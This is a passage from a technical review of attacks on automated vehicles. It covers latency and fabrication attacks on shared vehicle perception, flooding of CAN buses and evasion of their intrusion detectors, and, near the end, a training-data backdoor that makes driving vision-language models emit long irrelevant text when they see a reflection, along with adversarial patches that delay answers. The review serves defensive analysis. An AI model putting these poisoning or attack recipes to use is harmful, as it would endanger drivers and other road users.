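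Only finished detections have a published message standard, the *Collective Perception Service* (2023) from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. The message has fields for the sender, its sensors, the areas they cover and the objects they detected, but none for raw data or features. ETSI's *Collective Perception Service (CPS); Interoperability tests specification* (2024) sets out interoperability tests for the service. In the United States, SAE International's *Cooperative Perception Concept of Operations* (2025) describes possible uses and types of data. The industry association 5GAA (2026) has demonstrated roadside sensors in Sacramento that report vehicles and other road users without radios of their own.

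Ordinary customers' cars use a simpler system. *45.000 fewer crashes. It starts with a signal* (2025), from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, reports that 2.3 million Volkswagen vehicles can exchange hazard messages. A car that receives one displays a warning to the driver, according to Volkswagen's *A milestone for greater road safety*. Sharing raw data or features is still a research topic, so the most elaborate attacks target systems that no production car is known to use.

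### CP-Freezer

*CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes the first latency attack on cooperative perception. The attack targets non-maximum suppression (NMS) because a single sender can increase its workload, which grows with the square of the number of boxes. Other targets were less suitable. Jamming the radio would only make the receiver fall back on its own sensors, the neural network does the same amount of work for every input, and overloading the stage that merges the features would take many malicious vehicles.

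The compromised vehicle computes its normal feature grid, adds a perturbation and sends the result. The attacker chooses the perturbation to minimise

loss = λ₁ · L_conf + λ₂ · (L_shape + L_height)

L_conf works like the term of the same name in *Phantom Sponges*, pushing more boxes past the confidence threshold. L_shape, the share of boxes longer or wider than a limit such as 5 metres, keeps the boxes small so that they overlap less. L_height is the share of boxes at an implausible height, which the receiver's software might discard before NMS. As written, L_shape and L_height are based on counts and change in jumps, so they provide little useful gradient. The optimisation therefore probably depends mostly on L_conf.

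The attacker also has to account for transmission delay. The best perturbation depends on the receiver's current features, but the latest ones available describe the previous frame. In 100 ms, a car at 50 km/h crosses three to four of the grid's 0.4-metre cells. The attacker therefore estimates the receiver's movement and rotation from its reported positions, shifts the old grid to match, and corrects its own grid in the same way. On the algorithm Where2comm, the delay caused by the attack increased by 48 times with this correction and 0.7 times without it. On CoAlign, the correction slightly reduced the delay, even though it produced more boxes.

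The table shows the results on the graphics card of a test vehicle.

| Algorithm | Boxes before NMS, normal | Boxes before NMS, attacked | Time per frame, normal | Time per frame, attacked | Frames over 1.5 s |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AttFusion | 44 | 1,236 | 0.039 s | 2.98 s | 99.6% |
| CoAlign | 47 | 1,603 | 0.050 s | 4.08 s | 100% |
| V2VAM | 21 | 340 | 0.042 s | 1.01 s | 15.3% |
| Where2comm | 19 | 506 | 0.051 s | 2.25 s | 96.9% |

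The delay rose by over 90 times on CoAlign and by 89 times on AttFusion. The paper's summary reports delays of more than 3 seconds per frame with a 100% success rate, but only CoAlign averaged more than 3 seconds, and any delay over 1.5 seconds counted as a success. The tests used a real vehicle's computer, but the input was a recorded dataset from a driving simulator, and nobody drove the vehicle under attack. On a much faster card, the average delays were between 0.5 and 1.7 seconds.

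Even these delays are surprisingly long for so few boxes. By default, at most 1,000 boxes enter NMS, whereas NMS processed 19,000 in 31 ms in the Groundswell tests. Rotated boxes are harder to compare than upright ones, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. All four algorithms ran as public research code, and a manufacturer's faster version of NMS might remove much of the delay.

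CP-Freezer assumes white-box knowledge of the receiver's model, which is more plausible here than for a roadside patch. Vehicles that exchange features usually run the same network, so the attacker can copy it from the compromised car. Wang and colleagues leave black-box attacks on mixed fleets to future work. They call the attack real-time because an iteration takes 50 ms on the test vehicle. If an iteration is one of their ten optimisation steps, a full perturbation takes 500 ms, while a typical LiDAR delivers a new frame every 100 ms.

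### Adding and removing objects

The same channel can carry an evasion attack. In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) tested appearing and hiding attacks on all three forms of sharing. They used 300 simulated scenarios for each kind of attack. Each scenario had three to five connected vehicles, one of them malicious, and a target within 30 metres of the receiver.

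| What the vehicles share | Appearing attack succeeds | Hiding attack succeeds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raw LiDAR data | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Intermediate features | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Finished detections | 98.7% | 0.3% |

To add a car to raw data, the attacker calculates where the LiDAR's pulses would have hit it and moves the recorded points there. This requires no knowledge of the detector. Hiding a car is harder because other vehicles still send points from its surface. Replacing the attacker's own points with empty ground worked only 5% of the time, so the researchers covered the car with points from an artificial shape optimised to confuse the detector. To attack systems that share features instead of raw data, they took one gradient step per frame and moved the perturbation with the target. This took 89 ms on an in-vehicle computer, just within one LiDAR cycle.

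The last row of the table matters most for the systems closest to deployment, in which vehicles share finished detections and each receiver adds the others' boxes to its own. An attacker can invent a box by sending it, but cannot delete one that an honest vehicle reports. The success rates for appearing attacks are somewhat inflated because any overlap between a detected box and the intended location counted as a success.

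Zhang and colleagues also recorded data from three real cars at MCity, a test site in Michigan, and replayed it with the attacks added. In one scene, the attacker faked a vehicle crossing the path of a car that was turning right. The fake vehicle appeared in 76% of frames, and the Apollo driving software stopped the car. In another scene, the attack hid an approaching car for the first 45 of 50 frames while the car receiving the data pulled out of a parking space, and Apollo reported a collision.

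### Moving a real object by half a metre

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes PosePert, an attack that shifts the apparent position of a real neighbouring car by at most 0.5 metres per frame. Such small shifts are harder to detect than large fabrications. Over several frames, the receiver's tracker registers them as movement, and its prediction stage may then forecast a lane change.

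In single-frame tests with shifts of 0.5 to 2 metres, the attack moved the detected box close to the chosen position in 75 to 94% of simulated cases and 76% of cases recorded on real roads. It also succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the attacker and receiver used different networks with a shared feature format, so mixing networks across a fleet does not reliably protect against this attack.

The closed-loop simulation is the best evidence of how false shared data affects driving. When PosePert made a neighbouring car appear closer to the receiver's lane, the receiver braked unnecessarily in 9 of 12 runs and slowed by 11.7 km/h on average. When it made a stopped vehicle appear to be out of the lane, the receiver braked dangerously late in 4 of 10 runs. The simulation used a research driving system with separate perception, tracking and prediction stages, and the attack needed a suitable vehicle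 nearby.

### What a signature proves

The sender of a standard vehicle message digitally signs it with a secret key, and a certificate from a trusted authority confirms that the key belongs to an approved participant. If anyone alters the message on the way, the signature no longer matches.

A compromised car still has its signing key, so it can alter a detection before signing it, and the signature will still be valid. ETSI's collective perception standard requires receivers to check that the certificate permits this type of message, but checking whether the content is plausible is optional. Signatures are still useful because they block attackers who have only a radio, who must then break into an approved vehicle or roadside unit.

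Special hardware could in principle confirm that a sender ran unmodified software on genuine sensor data. Zhang, Zhang and Mao consider this check too slow for real-time messages. The check also would not help if an attacker used a laser or a printed patch to make the sender's sensors detect a false object, because the unmodified software would report that object.

### Detecting and reporting misbehaviour

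In standards for connected vehicles, a misbehaving participant is one that sends false or misleading messages with valid certificates, whether through malice or a fault. ETSI's *Misbehaviour Reporting service* (2026) sorts the possible checks into five classes. A receiver can look for:

- impossible values within one message
- contradictions with the sender's earlier messages
- contradictions with the receiver's map or other knowledge of its surroundings
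- contradictions with its own sensors
- contradictions with other types of message, or with messages from other senders

A car travelling at 900 km/h fails the first check. PosePert's half-metre shifts would probably pass the first three.

A vehicle that finds a contradiction can report it to a central authority, which may withdraw the sender's certificate. The vehicle sends the report when it next has a suitable connection and does not wait for an answer, so reporting can protect other people later but cannot help a car that must decide within the next second whether to brake. The 2026 specification has dedicated report formats for vehicles' own position messages and for hazard warnings, but none for shared detections. ETSI's *Pre-standardization study on Misbehavior Detection* (2020) had already listed open issues with messages that share detections.

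Privacy rules make it harder to establish which vehicles are trustworthy over time. Vehicles change their identifiers from time to time to prevent tracking, and after a change the sender must report every object as newly detected. A receiver then cannot easily link the new identifier to mistakes the vehicle made under the old one.

### Asking other vehicles

In Zhang and colleagues' own defence, CAD, each vehicle shares a simple map that marks areas as free, occupied or unknown. CAD raises an alarm if the combined detections include a car where an honest vehicle measured free space, or if they include no object in an occupied area. The paper's summary gives a detection rate of 91.5% with less than 3% false alarms, although the results for the individual attacks are between 81% and 84%. Attackers in this test falsified their own maps to match their fake data.

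CAD needs at least one honest vehicle with a view of the disputed area. In the simulated scenes, honest vehicles' maps covered 99.9% of the area within 10 metres of the receiver and 95.6% within 30 metres. Real traffic may have far fewer equipped vehicles for years, so coverage could be much worse. If only the attacker and the receiver are connected, there is no third source to settle a disagreement between them, as when two sensors in one car conflict.

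Small shifts also defeat most of these checks. When PosePert kept its shifts within 0.5 metres per frame, CAD detected only 5 to 13% of attacks in simulated traffic, because the shifted box still covered most of the space the real car occupied. Zhang, Zhang and Mao propose PoseGuard, which compares the vehicles' features only around objects that could affect the receiver's driving. It detected 58 to 84% of these attacks with a false alarm rate of 5%.

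PoseGuard mainly detects the amplification that attackers use to make false features outweigh genuine ones. It caught only 9 to 15% of single-frame attacks without amplification, and these attacks still succeeded in 42 to 68% of cases. An attacker who knows the defence could skip amplification, accept the lower success rate and try more often.

### Trusting the vehicle's own sensors

A distant sender can falsify every source except the receiver's own sensors. When CAD used only the receiver's own map, its detection rate in shared raw data fell from 81% to 72% for false objects and from 38% to 24% for missing objects. These figures include false and missing objects caused by the detector's ordinary mistakes as well as by attacks. The loss is moderate for false objects, and the receiver no longer has to trust maps from other vehicles.

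A car's sensors cannot check areas they don't reach, and cooperative perception exists to cover those areas. Zhang, Zhang and Mao argue that false objects in blind spots rarely matter because they tend to be far away. In the MCity test, however, a fake vehicle in a turning car's blind spot made the car stop. Another connected car could see that area, but on an emptier road there might not have been one.

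A sensible rule would let shared data add objects but never remove or move one that the car's own sensors measure well. This would block most hiding attacks on visible objects and much of PosePert's effect. The car would still be vulnerable to fake objects in blind spots, where it would have to choose between braking for something that may not exist and ignoring a warning that may be true.

### Checks that wait for the detections

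These comparisons don't help against CP-Freezer if they start only after perception has finished. CAD, for example, compares its maps with the list of detected objects. During a CP-Freezer attack, the receiver merges the features, runs its network and then spends seconds in NMS, so CAD has no list to compare until NMS ends. PercepGuard had the same problem with DetStorm's projected patterns.

Some checks add to the delay. ROBOSAC repeatedly runs perception with different subsets of senders until the results agree, and excludes the senders that don't fit. Against CP-Freezer, it brought AttFusion's accuracy score back up from 0 to 0.71. But each repetition ran the slow chain again, which raised the delay from 81 to 778 times the normal time. The normal time on that card is 18 ms per frame, so the delay was about 14 seconds.

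A check on the received features could run before NMS. LUCIA, an existing defence, compares the senders' whole feature grids and gives less weight to unusual ones. It almost never detected PosePert, which changes a tiny part of the grid. CP-Freezer is designed to create boxes everywhere, so its perturbation should stand out more, but neither paper tested LUCIA against it.

Adversarial training did not help. After retraining on CP-Freezer's perturbations, most of the models could no longer detect anything. V2VAM still worked, but the attack increased its delay by nearly 19 times.

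### Limiting the work and falling back

Wang and colleagues lowered the cap on boxes entering NMS from 1,000 to as few as 400, but the delay still rose by up to 20 times, or about 0.4 seconds on the fast card used for this test. They conclude that caps are only a partial remedy and may discard real objects.

The test stopped too early to settle this. Normal frames averaged only 19 to 47 boxes, so even a cap of 100 would leave room for busier scenes. It would also cut the number of pairs to about a sixteenth of that at 400 boxes. As with caps for camera detectors, an adaptive attacker could still use high-confidence false boxes to push real objects off the list.

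The number of detections accepted from other vehicles also needs a limit, because false ones can fill the object tracker. ETSI restricts the size of each message but lets a sender spread a longer list over several messages. The receiver would therefore have to count the objects from each sender over time, and also limit the total across all senders in case an attacker controls several identities.

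The most dependable protection against delay is to keep the vehicle's own perception running separately. The planner would use the combined result if it arrived before the deadline, and the vehicle's own detections otherwise. CP-Freezer could then do little more than a radio jammer, which Wang and colleagues dismissed as a weak attack because the vehicle can fall back on its own perception. Their experiments tested the cooperative chain without this fallback.

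Running two chains takes more computing power, and if they share a graphics card, the overloaded chain could slow the other one. The software must also be able to stop a late calculation, or unfinished frames will pile up. When the shared view is lost, the planner must be notified so that it treats an empty space behind a parked van as "unknown" instead of "clear". Zhang, Zhang and Mao call it an open problem to discard shared data and still detect hidden objects. Until it is solved, a car that falls back to its own sensors has to pass the van as slowly as a car with no radio.

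## Flooding the in-vehicle network and evading its intrusion detectors

A car that falls back on its own sensors still depends on the network connecting its computers to its brakes and steering. The small computers that run these functions, called control units, exchange many of their messages over one or more CAN buses. Bosch released the CAN standard in 1986, when cars had no outside connections, and a basic CAN message contains no proof of who sent it.

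### How a CAN bus chooses the next message

All the control units on a bus share one pair of wires, so only one can send at a time. Each message starts with an identifier, a number that indicates what the message is about and sets its priority. If two units start at the same moment, both send their identifiers bit by bit while monitoring the wires. A 0 overrides a 1, so a unit that sends a 1 but reads a 0 stops and tries again later.

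Suppose the identifiers were only four bits long and two units sent 0011 and 0101. The first bits match. At the second bit, the unit sending 0101 reads a 0 where it sent a 1, so it stops. The unit with the lower identifier, which always has priority, continues without losing any time.

This gets urgent messages through quickly, but an attacker can send low-numbered messages so often that the others rarely get a turn. Suppose the bus needs b milliseconds to send a particular message and everything already waiting ahead of it, while new higher-priority messages take up a share U of the bus's time. During a delay w, the bus also has to carry Uw of these new messages, so

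w = b + Uw, which gives w = b / (1 − U)

If b is 1 ms, the delay is 1.7 ms at U = 0.4, 10 ms at 0.9 and 100 ms at 0.99. At U = 1, the message never gets through. A moderate flood may therefore do no harm, while a slightly heavier one can stop control messages that the car needs every 10 or 20 ms.

An attacker can also silence a single control unit through CAN's error handling. Serag, Tang and colleagues (2025) explain in *SoK*, a review of 150 papers on CAN security, that each failed transmission adds 8 to a unit's error counter. The unit disconnects itself when the counter exceeds 255, which keeps a faulty unit from disturbing the rest. But if an attacker causes 32 such errors in a row, a healthy unit disconnects too.

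Researchers have paid little attention to defences against either attack. The review includes 88 papers on defences that mainly protect the integrity of messages and only five on defences that mainly protect availability. Availability also has the highest proportion of attacks that are easy to replicate and have no effective defence.

### Getting onto the network

A remote attacker first has to take over a control unit on the network. Researchers have done this through phone apps and wireless dongles plugged into the diagnostic port. Cellular, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth connections are other routes. An attacker with physical access can attach a device to the diagnostic port during a service, or to wiring behind a bumper or headlight. The device may have its own radio, so the attacker does not have to stay nearby.

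Attackers with physical access used to have much finer control over the signals on the wires than remote attackers did, but Serag and colleagues cite research in which malicious software gave remote attackers similar control on many ordinary control units. Flooding the network does not require such fine control, because a flood can consist entirely of valid messages.

Many cars have several buses connected by a gateway, a computer that passes on only certain messages. If an attacker floods the entertainment system's bus, a well-configured gateway keeps the flood away from the brakes. It can't protect them if the attacker has taken over a unit on the brakes' own bus, or the gateway itself.

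Camera images need a faster connection than classic CAN, which carries at most 1 million bits per second. One uncompressed colour image of 640 by 480 pixels contains about 7.4 million bits, so cars use dedicated video links or Ethernet. In the usual form of Ethernet, each device has its own cable to a switch, so a flood does not automatically reach every device. It can still use up the capacity of the driving computer's cable if the switch forwards it there.

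A newer form of Ethernet, 10BASE-T1S, again lets several devices share one cable. Serag and colleagues examined it alongside CAN FD and CAN XL, two successors to classic CAN. They conclude that most of CAN's security problems come from causes that other in-vehicle networks share, so replacing CAN would not by itself solve them.

### When the model works but its data does not

An attacker on the network can cause a driving error without tampering with the AI model. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h can brake at 6 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of about 16 metres. If forged messages give the speed as 30 km/h, the planner will calculate a stopping distance of less than 6 metres and may start braking 10 metres too late. Delaying the brake command has a similar effect.

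Control units commonly switch to a fallback when expected messages stop arriving, but neither a false but plausible speed nor a missed detection triggers that fallback.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (March 2026) compares several such attacks with attacks on the camera image. The tests used the Yahboom X3, a small wheeled robot that followed a track at 1 to 2 metres per second. A neural network chose a target point on the road from each camera image, and a controller steered towards it. Each attack had ten runs, each with 5 seconds of normal driving and 8 seconds under attack.

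| Attack | Average steering deviation | Drop in frame rate | Increase in processing time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.02 | – | – |
| Delay camera images | 0.07 | 75% | 1,317% |
| Discard camera images | 0.08 | 75% | 25% |
| Add noise to camera images | 0.20 | 1% | 8% |
| Replace camera images with artificial ones | 0.34 | 1% | 9% |
| Replace the model's output | 0.72 | 0% | 2% |
| Perturb the image, one step | 0.27 | 21% | 24% |
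| Perturb the image, ten steps | 0.42 | 69% | 3,360% |
| Project false lane lines | 0.27 | −4% | −7% |

The steering deviation is on the robot's own scale. Replacing the model's output had the largest average effect, but the standard deviation, 0.71, was almost as large as the average. The ten-step perturbation slowed the robot mainly because the attack ran on the robot's own computer. An attacker who prepared a universal perturbation in advance would not cause that slowdown.

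The two denial-of-service attacks hardly changed the steering values, but they may still have been harmful. The researchers compared each value with the average from normal driving and did not measure the robot's path. A command that arrives too late for a bend can still have an ordinary value. With a 75% drop, the robot received about 7.5 images per second and moved at most 27 cm between them, whereas a car at 50 km/h would move 1.9 metres.

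The researchers simulated the delays and losses in software, without a CAN bus or any other vehicle network. The comparison is therefore useful for recognising attacks but is little help in judging how easily someone could carry them out on a car. Although the researchers did not test one, a monitor could treat a low frame rate with normal steering as a sign of denial of service, and a constant steering bias with normal timing as a sign of altered commands.

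### Detectors that learn normal traffic

An intrusion detector monitors network traffic for signs of an attack. Some detectors look for known attack patterns, while others learn what normal traffic looks like and report deviations. *CAN We Trust Your Results?* (Koltai, Ács and Gazdag, 2026) groups detectors by whether they use timing and identifiers, message content, or both.

The first kind needs little computation. If a wheel-speed message normally arrives every 10 ms and an attacker adds forged copies, the gaps between messages shorten and the detector raises an alarm. Another method learns which message identifiers normally follow one another. Both should easily detect a flood.

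In a masquerade attack, the attacker first silences the real control unit and then sends forged messages with the same identifier at the same rate. The timing looks normal, so the detector has to examine the messages' content. One detection method trains a neural network to compress and reconstruct recent signals, such as wheel speed and engine speed. The network learns how these signals normally change together, so a false wheel speed that does not fit the engine speed produces a large reconstruction error.

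Message content is harder to interpret because manufacturers usually keep its encoding secret. A detector can use the raw bytes instead, but without information about which ones represent speed or temperature.

Lowering an intrusion detector's alarm threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (Hossain and Moriano, 2026) compared five detectors on recordings from a real car running on a test stand. With unaltered traffic, a neural network missed 25% of the attack messages and raised false alarms on 0.09% of the normal ones. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, missed 11% but raised false alarms on 0.21%.

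On a bus that carries 2,000 messages per second, a false-alarm rate of 0.09% amounts to about 6,000 false alarms per hour. A car could wait to respond until at least five of 100 consecutive messages trigger an alarm. If false alarms were independent, this would happen by chance about once in 400 hours. It would happen more often if they cluster, as they probably do, for example during an unusual manoeuvre. The rule would also miss an attack that needs only a few messages.

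These rates may not hold for another car. Koltai and colleagues tested five detectors on seven public datasets and found that performance can vary considerably from one dataset to another. A model may learn peculiarities of one recording instead of signs of an attack. Hossain and Moriano shuffled their messages before dividing them into training and test data, so both sets contained messages from the same recordings, which may have made detection easier. Koltai and colleagues also found that a widely cited study had apparently swapped two of its result counts, which inflated its scores. Its authors confirmed the inconsistency.

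### Hiding an attack from the detector

An attacker can apply an evasion attack to a CAN message much as they would to an image. But a classic CAN message has at most eight bytes of data, and changing its identifier or length may cause other units to ignore it. Researchers therefore usually change only the data bytes.

In 2024, researchers tested a black-box attack of this kind. They trained substitute detectors on normal traffic, of the sort an attacker could record from a car's diagnostic port, and on simulated flooding messages. They then designed perturbations on the substitutes and tried them on two other detectors. One was a basic neural network, and the other combined decision trees with a second layer for detecting unknown attacks. The researchers measured performance by the F1 score,

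F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of alarms that are correct and R, called recall, is the share of attacks the detector finds. The score fell from 95% to 38% for the basic detector and from 97% to 79% for the stronger one.

The basic detector missed every altered flooding message, while the stronger one still caught them all because its decision trees relied mainly on the identifier, which the attacker had left unchanged. But when the researchers altered normal messages, the stronger detector flagged 52% of them as attacks, up from 23% before the alteration.

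The flooding messages were also convenient for the attacker because they do harm by occupying the bus, so changing their data doesn't weaken the attack. By contrast, a forged speed works only if the receiving unit reads the wrong value, and changing the message to hide it may bring that value back towards normal.

*Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (Longari et al., 2025) tested evasion attacks on several detectors using two public datasets. The results depended on how much the attacker knew about the detector, so white-box tests can overstate what an outsider could achieve.

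Hossain and Moriano changed each byte by at most 5 out of 255. They designed the changes using the neural network, then reused them on the other detectors, which are all based on decision trees. The table shows the share of attack messages that three of the detectors missed before and after the strongest change.

| Detector | False speed reading | Reversing light switched on | Reversing light switched off |
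|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neural network | 25% → 21% | 11% → 46% | 63% → 86% |
| Random forest | 3% → 53% | 2% → 93% | 44% → 99.7% |
| Extra trees | 3% → 19% | 2% → 50% | 43% → 99.7% |

The before and after figures do not always cover the same messages, which may explain why the neural network seems to improve in one case. Extra trees, a more heavily randomised variant of the random forest, resisted the first two attacks better than the other tree-based detectors. Hossain and Moriano say that it generally missed less than 60%, but their results include the 99.7% in the last column.

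They also report that the neural network missed every altered message with a false engine temperature, but there were only six, and the network had also missed all 88 unaltered ones. They did not check whether altered messages would still have the intended effect on a car.

### When false alarms deny service

An attacker may prefer to make the detector raise alarms about harmless messages, so that the car's own response causes the denial of service. If the car blocks an identifier, it also loses the genuine messages that use it, because CAN does not show which unit sent a message. If the car stops, the attacker has disabled it without forging a dangerous command.

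The evidence on how easily attackers can cause such alarms is mixed. In the 2024 tests, false alarms rose by 29 percentage points for the stronger detector but only 1.5 for the basic one. In Hossain and Moriano's tests, the detectors flagged less than 2% of altered normal messages. The 2024 attack allowed larger changes, of up to 10 per byte, and the detector most vulnerable to it was already unreliable on new traffic. Even a low rate can still matter, because an attacker who finds one message that reliably triggers an alarm can send it repeatedly.

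### Separating networks and authenticating messages

Network separation limits how far an attack can spread. It works best if the brakes and steering are on a different bus from anything with a radio, and if the gateway forwards only the messages each side needs. The driving computer weakens this separation because it needs data from several networks, so an attacker who takes it over may reach all of them.

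Message authentication adds a short code that the sender computes from the data, a counter and a secret key. A receiver with the key can detect forged messages, and the counter exposes replayed ones. A classic CAN frame has a payload of at most eight bytes. If the code takes three, a random guess succeeds about once in 17 million attempts, but only five bytes remain for the data and the counter. CAN FD and CAN XL allow larger payloads.

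Authentication does not stop flooding. Receivers check a message's authentication code only after the message has gained access to the bus, so invalid messages can block valid ones. Authentication also fails if the attacker controls a unit that holds the key, as with the signed messages from compromised cars.

A rate limit counters flooding by restricting how often a unit may send messages. If the limit is in the unit's own software, an attacker who has taken over the unit can remove it, so it needs to be in separate hardware between the unit and the bus. A limit at the gateway protects other buses but not the one where the flood starts.

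### Combining detectors and responding to alarms

Combining detectors with different inputs makes evasion harder because an attacker has to get past all of them. A masquerade attack that passes a timing check, for example, can still fail a content check. A second detector that uses the same bytes as the first adds less, since both may miss the same attacks. In Hossain and Moriano's tests, all five detectors missed over 40% of the unaltered messages that switched the reversing light off.

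As with two sensors that disagree, a car that reacts to any one detector's alarm will have more false alarms, but if it waits for all its detectors to agree, an attacker needs to fool only one. Retraining a detector on altered messages could have a similar tradeoff, because the retrained detector might also flag unusual but harmless messages.

A car's response to an intrusion alarm should depend on the strength of the evidence and the harm a mistake could cause. After a single alarm, the car could record the event and check the suspicious value against another source, for example by comparing wheel speed with the motion its inertial sensors measure. It could slow down if the disagreement continued, and stop only if it could no longer trust data it needed for driving. The alarm also needs a route other than the affected bus, because a flood there could block it.

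Some protections work without identifying an attack. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* proposes discarding old camera images and limiting how far and how fast a command can turn the wheels, but does not test either measure. A steering limit would block a sudden swerve, but a small, constant steering bias could stay within the limit and still take the car out of its lane.

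## Attacks on driving systems that use language models

Some newer driving systems use a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for part of the driving task. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and outputs text. In a car, it can describe the scene or recommend an action. In DriveLM, a research system, the model receives images from six cameras and answers a chain of questions about what is there, what will happen next and what the car should do. A vision-language-action model also outputs the car's movement, usually as a trajectory.

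Developers hope language models will cope with situations too rare to learn from driving data alone. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) mentions videos of self-driving vehicles struggling with workers who direct traffic with hand-held signs. A model trained on large amounts of text and pictures may understand such a sign the first time it appears.

The drawback of using a language model is that it responds slowly. It produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires another pass through the network. *Devil is in Narrow Policy* (2026) lists response times for AutoVLA, a driving model, of 9.31 seconds when it wrote its waypoints as text, 3.95 seconds with special tokens for actions, and 1.31 seconds after further training. Even at the fastest of these times, a car at 50 km/h travels 18 metres before the model responds.

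Some designs therefore pair a slow model that reasons about the scene with a fast controller that keeps steering and braking in the meantime. LeapVAD, for example, has a fast process for real-time decisions and a slow one for complex situations. Having a fast and a slow mode does not guarantee a quick response, since all three AutoVLA times are for a design with both.

There is little public evidence on production cars. *VidDoS* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) names Wayve, Tesla and Li Auto as companies that increasingly use manual takeover, in which the car hands control back to its driver, but does not show that a language model decides when their cars do this. The published tests closest to industry practice use Alpamayo, a family of driving models released by Nvidia. Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) chose it for *ReasonBreak* because they knew of no other public model from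 industry that offered written reasoning, trajectories and the tools to test both.

### Making the answer longer

A language model stops when it produces a special end token. The time it takes is roughly

time = t₀ + n · t₁

where t₀ is the time to process the input, n the number of output tokens and t₁ the time per token. Teymoorianfard and colleagues measured this straight-line relationship on Alpamayo. An attacker who increases n delays the answer, much as sponge examples do. By the deadline formula, this endangers the car only if a driving decision has to wait for the answer.

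Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, planted a backdoor that makes a model ramble when it sees a reflection. They altered 10% of the front-camera images in DriveLM's training data as follows:

x′ = x + α(r ⊗ k)

Here x is the original image, r a picture of an object such as a bicycle, k a filter that makes it look like a reflection, and α a strength between 0.1 and 0.3. The result looks like a normal street scene with a faint reflection, as if in glass. The researchers also added a long, irrelevant story or fake update notice to the start of the matching answers. They then trained Qwen2-VL (2 billion parameters) and LLaMA-Adapter (7 billion) on the altered data.

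The table shows how often the passage appeared when a test image contained the reflection.

| Reflection | Qwen2-VL, story | Qwen2-VL, notice | LLaMA-Adapter, story | LLaMA-Adapter, notice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Car | 4% | 46% | 24% | 22% |
| Bus | 0% | 19% | 13% | 29% |
| Bicycle | 22% | 39% | 24% | 43% |
| Motorbike | 6% | 12% | 28% | 42% |
| Bird | 0% | 43% | 14% | 32% |
| Person | 0% | 36% | 23% | 36% |

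The paper's text swaps the two models' bicycle figures. With the bicycle and the update notice, poisoning 20% of the images instead of 5% raised the backdoor's success rate on LLaMA-Adapter from 3% to 71%, while a score for the quality of the model's answers fell only from 72 to 69. The backdoor also worked in 37% of cases when the reflection appeared in the rear camera, compared with 43% in the front camera used for training. Models trained on bicycle reflections also reacted to motorbikes.

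Liu and colleagues measured the delay only in words. In their example, LLaMA-Adapter's average answer grew by about 30%, from 177 to 229 words. Even without an attack, a car that waited for a 177-word answer before braking would be unsafe. The story appeared in only 28% of the answers under attack, so if it caused the whole increase, those answers grew by about 186 words on average, roughly doubling in length.

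The attacker needs access to a large share of the training data, but might not need to be near the car afterwards, since windows and puddles often produce reflections. The researchers tested no defences, and they added all their reflections digitally, so it is unclear whether real ones would work.

Verbose images, an earlier attack on general vision-language models, contain faint changes that make the end token less likely. The attack does not alter the training data. According to Gu and colleagues, it made answers about eight times longer. It hardly works on models that process video, because sampling and merging frames dilutes the changes. When Tang and colleagues tried it on driving videos, the average answer of one model, Qwen3-VL-4B, grew only from 2.0 to 2.4 tokens.

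Their own attack, VidDoS, puts the same conspicuous patch in the corner of every frame. The model has to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver needs to take over. The optimisation minimises

loss = L_text + λ₁ · L_short + λ₂ · L_end

L_text is small when the model follows a long, repetitive target text. L_short penalises answers that start with "yes", "no" or the end token, and L_end penalises a high probability of ending during the first part of the answer. The patch is a universal perturbation. The table gives averages for one set of driving videos.

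| Model | Tokens, normal | Tokens, attacked | Time, normal | Time, attacked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 2 | 395 | 0.16 s | 15.57 s |
| Video-LLaVA-7B | 2 | 411 | 0.38 s | 11.47 s |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 28 | 334 | 1.12 s | 9.38 s |

The delay in Qwen's answer grew about 97-fold. The paper's summary reports an increase of more than 15-fold, but 15 is the number of seconds added.

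Tang and colleagues compared the delays with the 2.72 seconds a driver needs to regain control. In a simulated video stream, the models' answers came too late to leave the driver that much time. The researchers did not test the attack on a moving car, and they had white-box access to the models. They also inserted the patch digitally at a fixed place in the picture. A sticker on the lens would stay in place, but a roadside poster would move through the view and change size. In a separate test, placing the patch at random positions reduced the added delay from 6.7 to 4.2 seconds, which suggests that the attack would still cause delays if the patch moved somewhat.

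### Limiting the length and the wait

VidDoS succeeded despite a limit of 512 tokens per answer. The table shows that each extra token took Qwen about 39 ms, so 512 tokens take about 20 seconds. A limit of 20 tokens would keep the answer under a second. Since a yes or no needs only two tokens, a limit this tight would remove most of the danger for yes-or-no questions with almost no drawback.

A limit is harder to set for a model that reasons before it acts. *Devil is in Narrow Policy* describes a model that identifies important objects, writes an explanation of about 100 words and chooses a type of manoeuvre before it outputs a trajectory. If the limit cuts the answer off during the explanation, the car gets no trajectory at all. The reflection backdoor has a similar effect because it puts an irrelevant passage first, so the limit cuts off the useful answer. Separate limits for the reasoning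 and the action would be better, with the software forcing the model to move on to the action when the reasoning reaches its limit.

A fast fallback controller protects against the remaining delay. If the slow model misses its deadline, the controller continues to follow the lane and brake for obstacles. The car loses only the slow model's advice, though this may still matter at the roadworks where it needed that advice. Like the backups described earlier, the controller needs computing resources that the attack cannot exhaust.

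### Patches on advertising panels

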